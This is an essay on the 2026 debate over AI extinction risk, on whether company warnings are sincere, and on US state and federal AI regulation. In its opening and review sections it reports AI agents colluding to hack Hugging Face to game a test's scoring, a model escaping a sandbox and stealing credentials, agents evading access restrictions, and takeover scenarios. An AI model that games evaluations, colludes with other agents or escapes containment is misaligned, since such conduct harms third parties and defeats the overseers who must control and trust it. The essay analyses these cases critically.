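For most of the two years before the summer of 2026, the people who warned of catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument, according to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr. Then in July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, and the OpenAI researchers running it didn't know what the agents were doing. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

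The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They did so mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores, so that they could game it. OpenAI and METR also described gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures.

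This is good evidence that AI systems can act outside their instructions in large numbers and against a real target. It also fits MIRI's account of goals, in which a system can do harm by pursuing a goal persistently, without any malice. Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get a good result in a test.

Anthropic had seen related behaviour in its own experiments. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that an Anthropic model broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to finish a task. The newspaper cautions that controlled tests like this don't show that today's systems can escape into the real world. This is fair about Anthropic's experiments, but it doesn't apply to the July attack, because Hugging Face is a real company.

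The attack was still far from causing extinction. People discovered it, investigated it and published their findings. To kill everyone, an AI would need far greater abilities, a goal that human survival interfered with, and a way to overcome every attempt to stop it. Hubinger is alarmed about the next decade but says the risk from today's models is low.

A sceptic can accept all these facts and blame OpenAI. Gebru's comparison of a rogue model to a collapsed bridge fits the case well. OpenAI tested its agents' hacking abilities in an environment that failed to contain them, and the agents hacked an outside party. On this reading, developers who reward systems for high scores shouldn't be surprised when the systems find unintended ways to raise them, and the remedy is competent engineering and perhaps legal action.

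Safety researchers could agree with nearly all of that, since they have long predicted that a system might pursue the score and neglect the task. But they doubt that competent engineering will be enough once the systems are much more capable. Engineers made bridges safer partly by studying those that fell, and that method would not work for a failure that left no survivors.

Informed people hold very different views after the attack and the warnings that followed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Insider.gr writes that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all, and that it probably won't, though the odds are worryingly high.

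### Doctorow's locomotive

Cory Doctorow shares the safety community's distrust of AI companies but thinks talk of catastrophic risk is a distraction at best and a cynical sales trick at worst. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, he writes that a conscious being is not a "word-guessing app" with more computing power.

The obvious reply, which MIRI would also give to Andreessen's remark about toasters, is that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. Doctorow should appreciate this, since he has spent years describing what corporations do to people, and corporations aren't conscious in any ordinary sense. The argument for danger assumes that a system can carry out long plans, that it has an aim its makers didn't intend, and that people fail to correct it in time. Each assumption is open to dispute, and a critic who is sure the danger is imaginary should say which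 one is wrong. Doctorow shows convincingly that companies use AI to inflate their share prices, but that doesn't tell us whether any of the three assumptions is wrong.

His locomotive analogy makes a better, more technical argument. If language models are the wrong kind of machine, making them larger won't turn them into a superintelligence. The Argument replies that AI models keep improving rapidly in every way anyone knows how to measure. Improvement alone can't settle the matter, because breeders could have kept producing faster horses for centuries without getting a locomotive. But rapid improvement makes it harder to be confident about where language models will stop improving.

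Part of Doctorow's book could also support the safety community's case. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and hand it more power as it automates the economy. Safety researchers call the slow version of this "gradual disempowerment". Firms and governments each find it sensible to give machines a little more authority, until people can no longer take it back, without any machine seizing power. Doctorow's reverse centaur, the worker who takes orders from an algorithm, looks like an early stage of the same process.

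Brennan has answered Torres at length, but nobody in the safety community seems to have published a comparable answer to Klein and Taylor's book. The reply to Doctorow wouldn't fully answer Klein and Taylor, because they count AI among the planetary risks. A reply to them would have to address politics, especially why people who fear AI companies' products so often go to work for those companies.

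### Safety writers on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the best-known argument that superintelligence would cause human extinction, but several reviewers who also fear superintelligence thought it didn't prove the claim in its title. Clara Collier writes in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that the most controversial premise among people who worry about superintelligence is the "intelligence explosion", in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it soon surpasses all of humanity combined. She argues that the book's conclusion depends on this sudden jump, yet the book spends two sentences on the idea in its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't depend on a fast jump, but Collier disagrees.

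The speed of AI progress matters to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence. If progress is gradual, each generation of AI will resemble the last closely enough for researchers to learn from earlier failures. Collier says that most people working on the problem believe something like this, and that it's why they think the work is worth doing. On their view, the attack on Hugging Face was useful because it exposed a dangerous tendency while the damage was still limited. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such lessons will carry over to a system powerful enough to kill everyone. They compare this to testing a spacecraft only on Earth and then expecting it to survive near Mars.

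Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that comparison and objects that they never make clear why they expect such a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are too powerful to stop. He also questions their analogy with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but left them craving ice cream. Nobody supervised evolution, but engineers training an AI can pause, test it and change course.

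Kraus also doubts that a hostile AI would necessarily win. By the time a superintelligence appears, there might be billions of other capable AI agents in its way, and people could use simpler models to watch for signs of scheming. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the other agents might collude with one another and leave humans out. Kraus answered in December 2025 that people might prevent widespread collusion without making every system perfectly safe. Seven months later, about 700 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents joined an attack. They were all in one company's test, so this is weak evidence of how rival systems would behave, but collusion between AI agents now looks more plausible.

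The July attack also bears on the book's central story, in which a fictional AI called Sable escapes from its makers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus finds it implausible that Sable's makers do no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI. OpenAI's researchers missed the July attack while it was happening, which fits the story, but within weeks people knew that AI agents had done it, which supports Kraus's second objection.

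The Argument's reviewer accepts about half of the book. She readily believes that a superintelligence with its own goals could kill everyone, and likens people's plans for containing it to five-year-olds' plots to outwit a parent. But she says the book barely argues for two premises it needs: that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers questions brilliantly but has no long-term aims, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. Yudkowsky tells people who want to wait that if a plane has an even chance of crashing, you ground it first and test it afterwards. That is good advice if the odds are even, but the reviewer wants him to establish the odds. She would still stop companies from trying to build a superintelligence.

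Transformer's *Book Review* agrees that the danger is real but thinks the book neglects recent evidence and never properly explains why an AI with strange goals would exterminate people. It points out that humans keep monkeys around. A reader replied in the comments that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. Both could be right, because monkeys have survived but have little say over what happens to their forests. Their situation is closer to the "disempowerment" in the AI Impacts question than to extinction.

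Collier's most damaging criticism is that Yudkowsky's conclusions have hardly changed since 2008, although the technology has. He predicted catastrophe when he expected programmers to write an AI by hand. He still predicts it now that developers train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, partly because nobody writes the AI by hand. This raises the suspicion that his belief does not depend on the evidence.

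Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the danger comes from superintelligence itself, however people build it. That position is consistent, but it means that today's systems provide little evidence about the danger either way, so the attack on Hugging Face shouldn't add much support to their case. Researchers who put the risk nearer to 10 per cent have a stronger basis for citing the attack as evidence, provided they would lower their estimates if the next generation of agents behaved well.

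## Do the people who warn believe it, and do they act on it?

Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone should probably behave differently from someone who thinks it has no chance of doing so. A person's statements can't establish which view they hold, because an insincere person can make them just as easily. Better evidence is what economists call a costly signal, an act requiring a sacrifice that someone who did not believe the claim would be unlikely to make. For example, a man who says the ice on a lake is too thin, and then walks two miles round the shore to get home, probably believes what he said.

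The man who takes a detour around the ice might just like walking. Doing something difficult is weak evidence of a belief if the person had another reason to do it. And even the longest detour would show only that he thought the ice was thin.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the warnings of September 2026, had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model gets its basic abilities from enormous amounts of data. In a post quoted at length in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", which he called "a hubristic gamble".

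Coxon told the BBC there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" if progress doesn't slow, according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. The figure in many headlines, more than 10 per cent within a decade, came from Evan Hubinger, who was agreeing with him. Coxon also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, but he fears later ones that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

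His resignation cost him money. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares vest, or become theirs to keep, only after six. He would have received his first shares in early November, shortly before Anthropic sold stock to the public. Mills doesn't say what they would have been worth.

Coxon told Mills he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of Anthropic, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could gain from his own warning if extinction warnings attract investors. He also became famous, and Gizmodo noted that he had a Wikipedia article within a day. He could hardly have expected that, since more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, as Lichtenberg points out, and none of them had drawn as much attention.

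Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk in 2024, when he resigned from OpenAI's governance team because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI then asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose even their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although by his own account the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in *Vox*, OpenAI dropped them and he kept his shares, but he couldn't have known this would happen when he refused.

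It would be very strange for either man to do this as a marketing stunt. Kokotajlo might have refused to sign on principle even if he had thought the danger was modest, and Coxon may have wanted to leave anyway, but serious worry is the simplest explanation for both. They could still be wrong. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change".

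### The employees who stay

Most of the worried employees, including Hubinger, have not resigned. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody at these companies believes that stopping alone would help.

Whether staying at an AI company fits with believing the warning depends on the employee's job. Hubinger works on making AI systems safer, and if he left, Anthropic would go on building them with one fewer person working on the problem. One would expect him to stay if he believes his own warning. It is harder to understand why a pretraining researcher would stay, since that work makes the models more capable. Coxon did that job and concluded that he could no longer be part of it.

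Hubinger also took a risk by telling the public that his employer had no solution to its most important problem while it was preparing to sell shares. But he kept his job, and a company that takes pride in its openness may not punish such remarks. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Senior employees usually own the most shares, so they would lose the most from a halt. The computer scientist Wendy Hall nevertheless told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the expected share sales.

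Private behavior is better evidence of belief because it isn't publicity. Coxon told the BBC that some AI workers were "considering buying land somewhere" because rapid progress made them afraid of instability. This account is second-hand, and the workers were only considering it. For employees, it supports Klein and Taylor's theory of private escape a little more than Coxon's own case does. But land, like a bunker, is no protection against a superintelligence, which suggests that these workers fear upheaval at least as much as extinction.

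Coxon wrote in his post that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but also that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Most of the coverage passed over the second remark, though Fortune (2026) quotes it. The belief seems to be much stronger at Anthropic than across the industry.

### What the companies have given up

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. In August it said it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another of its agents got round restrictions on internet access, it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably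 stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The pauses must have been expensive, but OpenAI had reasons for them besides fear of extinction. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's computers would want to stop and investigate even if its directors dismissed the risk of extinction, and few businesses would buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will slow down for some dangers, but we can't infer much from them about what Sam Altman believes about extinction.

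Anthropic's decision to hold back its model Mythos, which it said could escape from a test environment on its own, is a similar case. Amodei later wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost much of its lead of several months. The sacrifice was real, but Anthropic made it to prevent hacking rather than extinction.

Anthropic's next delay comes closer to testing whether the company believes in the larger danger. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The company will also wait 14 days after it finishes training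 a model that advances the state of the art before using that model for research meant to make the next one more capable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, so it is harder to explain as damage control.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The company also kept releasing products as usual in the meantime. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but funds that follow a stock index had to buy them that day, so it is hard to say how much the essay contributed.

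The best evidence that the delay was real is Anthropic's October prospectus, in which the company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks of buying its shares. The company also warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors and reduce its revenue. Lying in a prospectus is dangerous, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, and a company that saw caution purely as advertising would have had less reason to present it to investors as a drawback.

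### The pledge and the share sales

The strongest evidence against Anthropic is that in February 2026 it dropped a safety policy commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

A promise to stop is valuable only if the company keeps it when stopping hurts. Anthropic kept this promise while that was easy and gave it up when competition made it hard. That is a strong reason not to trust Anthropic's promises, but weaker evidence that its fears are insincere, because a company that sincerely feared AI might also conclude that stopping on its own was useless.

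The companies' fundraising is also ambiguous evidence of whether their executives believe the warnings. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down while Anthropic, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. Its share sale in November, the largest in history, raised $81.3 billion. Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own development, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Executives who own shares have an obvious reason not to end the race, but any company that means to stay in it needs capital, whatever its directors believe.

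### Would they stop if they meant it?

Meredith Whittaker and later critics have told the people who warn of AI extinction to unplug their machines if they mean it. To judge how strong this objection is, suppose that only two companies, A and B, matter. This is close to Alberto's view, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier.

The figures in the table are invented. One column gives A's share of the market, which is all a company indifferent to extinction would care about. For a company that also fears extinction, the last column subtracts 10 points for every percentage point of risk.

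| | Risk of extinction | Score for A if it cares only about its market share | Score for A if it also fears extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 2% | 50 | 50 − 20 = **30** |
| A races, B slows down | 9% | 100 | 100 − 90 = **10** |
| A slows down, B races | 9% | 0 | 0 − 90 = **−90** |
| Both race | 10% | 50 | 50 − 100 = **−50** |

If B is racing, A does better by racing too, whether it is indifferent (50 versus 0) or frightened (−50 versus −90). Someone who sees A race therefore learns almost nothing about what A believes. A's beliefs affect its choice only if B slows down. An indifferent A then races ahead (100 versus 50), while a frightened A also slows down (30 versus 10).

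So the argument that "they would stop if they meant it" is weak against one company but much stronger against all of them together. If both slow down, neither loses market share, and the risk falls from 10 to 2 per cent. Companies that feared the risk and could check on one another would have no good excuse for refusing to slow down together. Even Coxon, who thinks neither of his former employers is acting responsibly, says a slowdown would have to include China.

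A better test of sincerity is therefore whether a company supports limits that would bind both it and its rivals, and whether it lets outsiders check that it complies. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, in which AI company employees asked for government help in slowing development, meets the first part of that test. But signers didn't have to give up anything, and because senior figures from both OpenAI and Anthropic signed, ordinary employees ran little risk of displeasing their bosses.

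*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, goes a little further. Besides calling for coordination, it commits Anthropic immediately to giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's. The evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not unwelcome conclusions. Infobae remarks that being watched is the only thing Anthropic agreed to do alone, and that it isn't the same as slowing down. That was a fair criticism in September. But a frightened company that wanted to reach the top row of the table would need a way to earn its rivals' trust, and inspection is a sensible place to start. Companies also can't easily agree on limits in private, because competition law may forbid it.

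The November measures fit the same pattern. Anthropic waits 14 days on its own before using a new model to improve the next, but wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. This could mean that Anthropic will accept a short delay alone and a longer one if its rivals do the same, or that it does the minimum and leaves the rest to a law that may never pass. Only its behaviour under such a law would show which reading is right.

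The inspections have also been less thorough than Amodei promised. The blogger thezvi, who shares the fear of superintelligence, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

### The case for a careful builder

In the table, one percentage point of extinction risk counts as no worse than losing a tenth of the market. This assumption favours the companies, because one percentage point means 80 million deaths in expectation. A company that thought that risk worse than losing half the market would slow down alone, even if doing so cut the risk only from 10 to 9 per cent. So a company that puts lives first can't defend racing by saying it would otherwise lose business. It has to claim that slowing down would not reduce the danger, or would even increase it, because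 somebody more reckless would take the lead.

Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because he thinks the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong.

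Anthropic is supposed to improve the odds for everybody through what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which its good practices put pressure on competitors. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

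That mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI did promise to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic had. But the industry's history counts against the argument, because people who feared a reckless race have repeatedly added new competitors to it. Mounk, a political scientist, and Mallaby, a biographer of Demis Hassabis, discussed this pattern on Mounk's podcast. DeepMind's co-founders Hassabis and Shane Legg met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman discussed OpenAI in 2015 as a safer alternative to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough.

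Mallaby doesn't think they were lying. He compares them to other people who are both excited and frightened by a technology and go ahead anyway. Mounk recalls Geoffrey Hinton's remark that the thrill of discovery is impossible to resist, even for someone very worried about where it leads. This mix of excitement and fear probably describes many founders better than cynicism or heroism does. But it is a weak defence, because an ambitious person would like to believe that "no one else will be careful". Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he did notice what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

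Amodei concedes that being in front also speeds up the whole field, and adds in a note that a company can lead a race to the top to some extent without being the leading company. Thezvi argues that if a company in second place can also spread good practices, Anthropic has less reason to build the most powerful models as fast as it does.

Amodei still opposes a full pause. He calls it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI's benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". Thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he expects Anthropic to notice in time. The objection is stronger now that Anthropic has withdrawn its written pledge to stop, leaving only Amodei's statement in an essay. Thezvi also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every country and company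 joined, which is a good question because the answer can't depend on the fear of losing to a rival.

None of this makes Amodei insincere. He believes that people can make the risk "very small" with the right choices, so he can build AI without contradicting himself. Critics who ask why he builds something he expects to kill everyone attribute to him a view closer to Yudkowsky's. The sharper contradiction is between Amodei and a member of his own staff, Hubinger, who says that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to solve the problem.

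### Campaigners outside the companies

Outside campaigners aren't building AI, so they have nothing to stop, but some of them gave up earlier work or plans. Hinton left Google, and Yudkowsky's institute dropped its plan to build a superintelligence itself. If that plan was as ambitious as Yudkowsky said at the time, dropping it was a considerable sacrifice.

People who warn of extinction now have an incentive to keep doing so. MIRI depends on donations, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, so a campaigner who decided that AI was safe would lose income and reputation. This might explain why someone keeps campaigning after the evidence has changed. It doesn't explain as well why anyone began, since there was very little money or fame in fearing AI in the early 2000s.

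Mounk found Soares extremely pessimistic about the technology but surprisingly optimistic about the chance that governments would stop it. Mallaby thinks people who want radical government action typically exaggerate the problem and play down the difficulty of the solution. Mallaby's description may fit some campaigners' rhetoric, but it doesn't show that they are pretending. Someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone has good reason to ask for a treaty, even if he privately doubts that governments will sign it.

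## What the warnings have done to law and political power

Even a sincere warning can give power to the wrong people. Critics on the left suspect that fear of extinction has helped the largest AI companies, the American right, or both. If they are right, some evidence should appear in the laws politicians have passed or blocked since 2023, the money donors spent on the 2026 elections, and the Trump administration's actions.

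### The capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to protect themselves. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article on a conservative website, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

In AI, the argument is that when a company tells legislators its technology could kill everyone, the legislators respond by demanding licences, tests or audits. Complying costs a small company about as much as a large one, so the large one pays and its smaller rivals give up. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half its revenue on it. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend roughly 0.015 per cent.

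Left-wing critics have suspected AI companies of using warnings to seek regulatory capture since at least May 2023, when Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that the government license AI developers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Donald Trump's AI adviser, made the same charge from the right in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). According to Lee (2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*), Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory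 capture"*).

The left and Sacks make the same factual claim, though they want opposite remedies. The bills legislators have considered since 2024 are a reasonable test of that claim.

### The state bills

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, came directly out of worries about catastrophe. It would have made developers take safety precautions before training the most powerful models. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, thresholds no small start-up could reach.

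Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). If the largest companies had wanted such rules, they would presumably have supported it. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Marc Andreessen's venture-capital firm also lobbied against it, and that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon wrote this 15 months after Altman suggested licences to the Senate.

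Anthropic's position was less clear. It first pressed for amendments, including one that, Fortune (2024) reported, meant a company would be punished only if its model harmed the public. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was "not certain of this" (quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Newspapers disagreed about whether this counted as support. Anthropic was helping to write the rules that would govern it, which deserves some suspicion, but the amendment made the bill easier on every developer, including Anthropic's rivals.

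Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also lists the Center for AI Safety among its supporters. Prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, joined the companies in opposing it, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). In 2026, however, Khanna called the loss of human control over AI "a real risk".

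Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He thought the bill was too easy on small developers, which is close to the opposite of regulatory capture.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which became law. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) answered Sacks by pointing to this exemption and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. Amodei had told KQED (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*) that the company did not want to "stifle competition or even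 just be accused of stifling competition".

New York's RAISE Act, which also applies only to large developers, takes effect in January 2027. Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote it, ran for Congress in 2026 and became the main target of the industry's campaign spending.

In Utah, the White House opposed a Republican legislator's AI bill. Doug Fiefia, who used to work for Google, proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill put the heaviest duties on companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5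 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back.

The simple version of the capture argument therefore fits the evidence poorly. The bills spared small companies, and the largest companies mostly fought the first and most demanding bill. Anthropic is the exception, but the exemption it says it proposed is hard to explain as an attempt to crush start-ups.

### Subtler kinds of capture

An exemption protects a start-up only while it stays small. In the example above, a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 2 per cent of it, or $10 million, on compliance. That would be a nuisance, but it would hardly stop a company that plans to spend far more than that on training a model.

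Approval before release would be a much bigger obstacle than publishing a safety plan, because a company couldn't sell a new product while it waited. Sacks calls this "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what it contains. Kahn sides with Amodei. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's joke that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to follow more rules than OpenAI does, and adds that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He concedes that food safety rules probably favour the big chains a little, but argues that diners are better off with them.

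Critics on the right also ask who would do the inspecting. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that METR, the research group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Townhall adds that some of Anthropic's early investors are major donors to AI safety groups.

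These connections are a good reason to want evaluators whom the government pays and Anthropic does not choose. They are weaker evidence of a plot to keep out competitors. A friendly inspector might go easy on Anthropic, but that would hurt a small company only if the same inspector also had power over that company. Amodei wants a law that would give evaluators a role at every leading company, so the worry isn't baseless.

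Townhall names Meta as the rival with the most to lose, because it releases open models that anyone can download and run. A rule that effectively banned such models would help Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to closed ones. But Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in a year, so it doesn't fit the capture argument, in which regulation hurts struggling newcomers. The dispute over open models is mostly between very large companies, though a ban would also hurt the small companies that build on those models.

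Sacks tried a different argument in September 2026, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman agreed. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead", since they led the field and needed nobody's permission, and to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had by then left the White House job and was chairing the president's council of science advisers. He said that if the companies refused to slow down without new rules, he would know they had only wanted regulatory capture.

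This test is fairer than his 2025 accusation because Anthropic could pass it. Anthropic did part of what he had asked when it delayed its next model that November. But a frightened company would also ask for a rule that binds its rivals.

### Attempts to override the states

Much of the industry's effort has gone into stopping states from regulating AI at all. In 2025 Republicans in Congress attached a ten-year ban on state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic had opposed it. Amodei says that he would prefer one national standard to 50 state ones, but that the ban offered none in exchange.

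Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband grants. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

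Colorado passed a law in 2024 on discrimination by automated systems, a present harm of the kind that critics accuse extinction warnings of obscuring. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over it, and the state gave way before any court had ruled. The governor signed a weaker replacement in May 2026. Musk had supported a bill about AI catastrophe in 2024, so his company's lawsuit fits the critics' suspicion that some people in the industry prefer rules about future harms to rules about present ones. However, OpenAI and Andreessen's firm opposed the catastrophe bill.

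Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft AI bill in June 2026 that would have frozen state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would stop states from adding their own rules for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

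The industry's case for overriding state AI laws resembles the capture argument. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says that inconsistent state rules are especially hard on small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He has a point, because hiring lawyers to study 50 rulebooks is also a fixed cost. But a strict national law would solve that problem just as well as a lenient one. His association also claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

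Some leading supporters of the campaign against state AI laws, including Trump and Sacks, dismiss the extinction warnings or accuse those who give them of fear-mongering. This is a reason to doubt that the warnings are the industry's tool for controlling the law, since one would then expect the people who spread them to lead the campaign.

### The money

People in the AI industry funded both sides of the argument in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The first large super PAC devoted to AI, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. The table compares the two networks, using figures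 mostly from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
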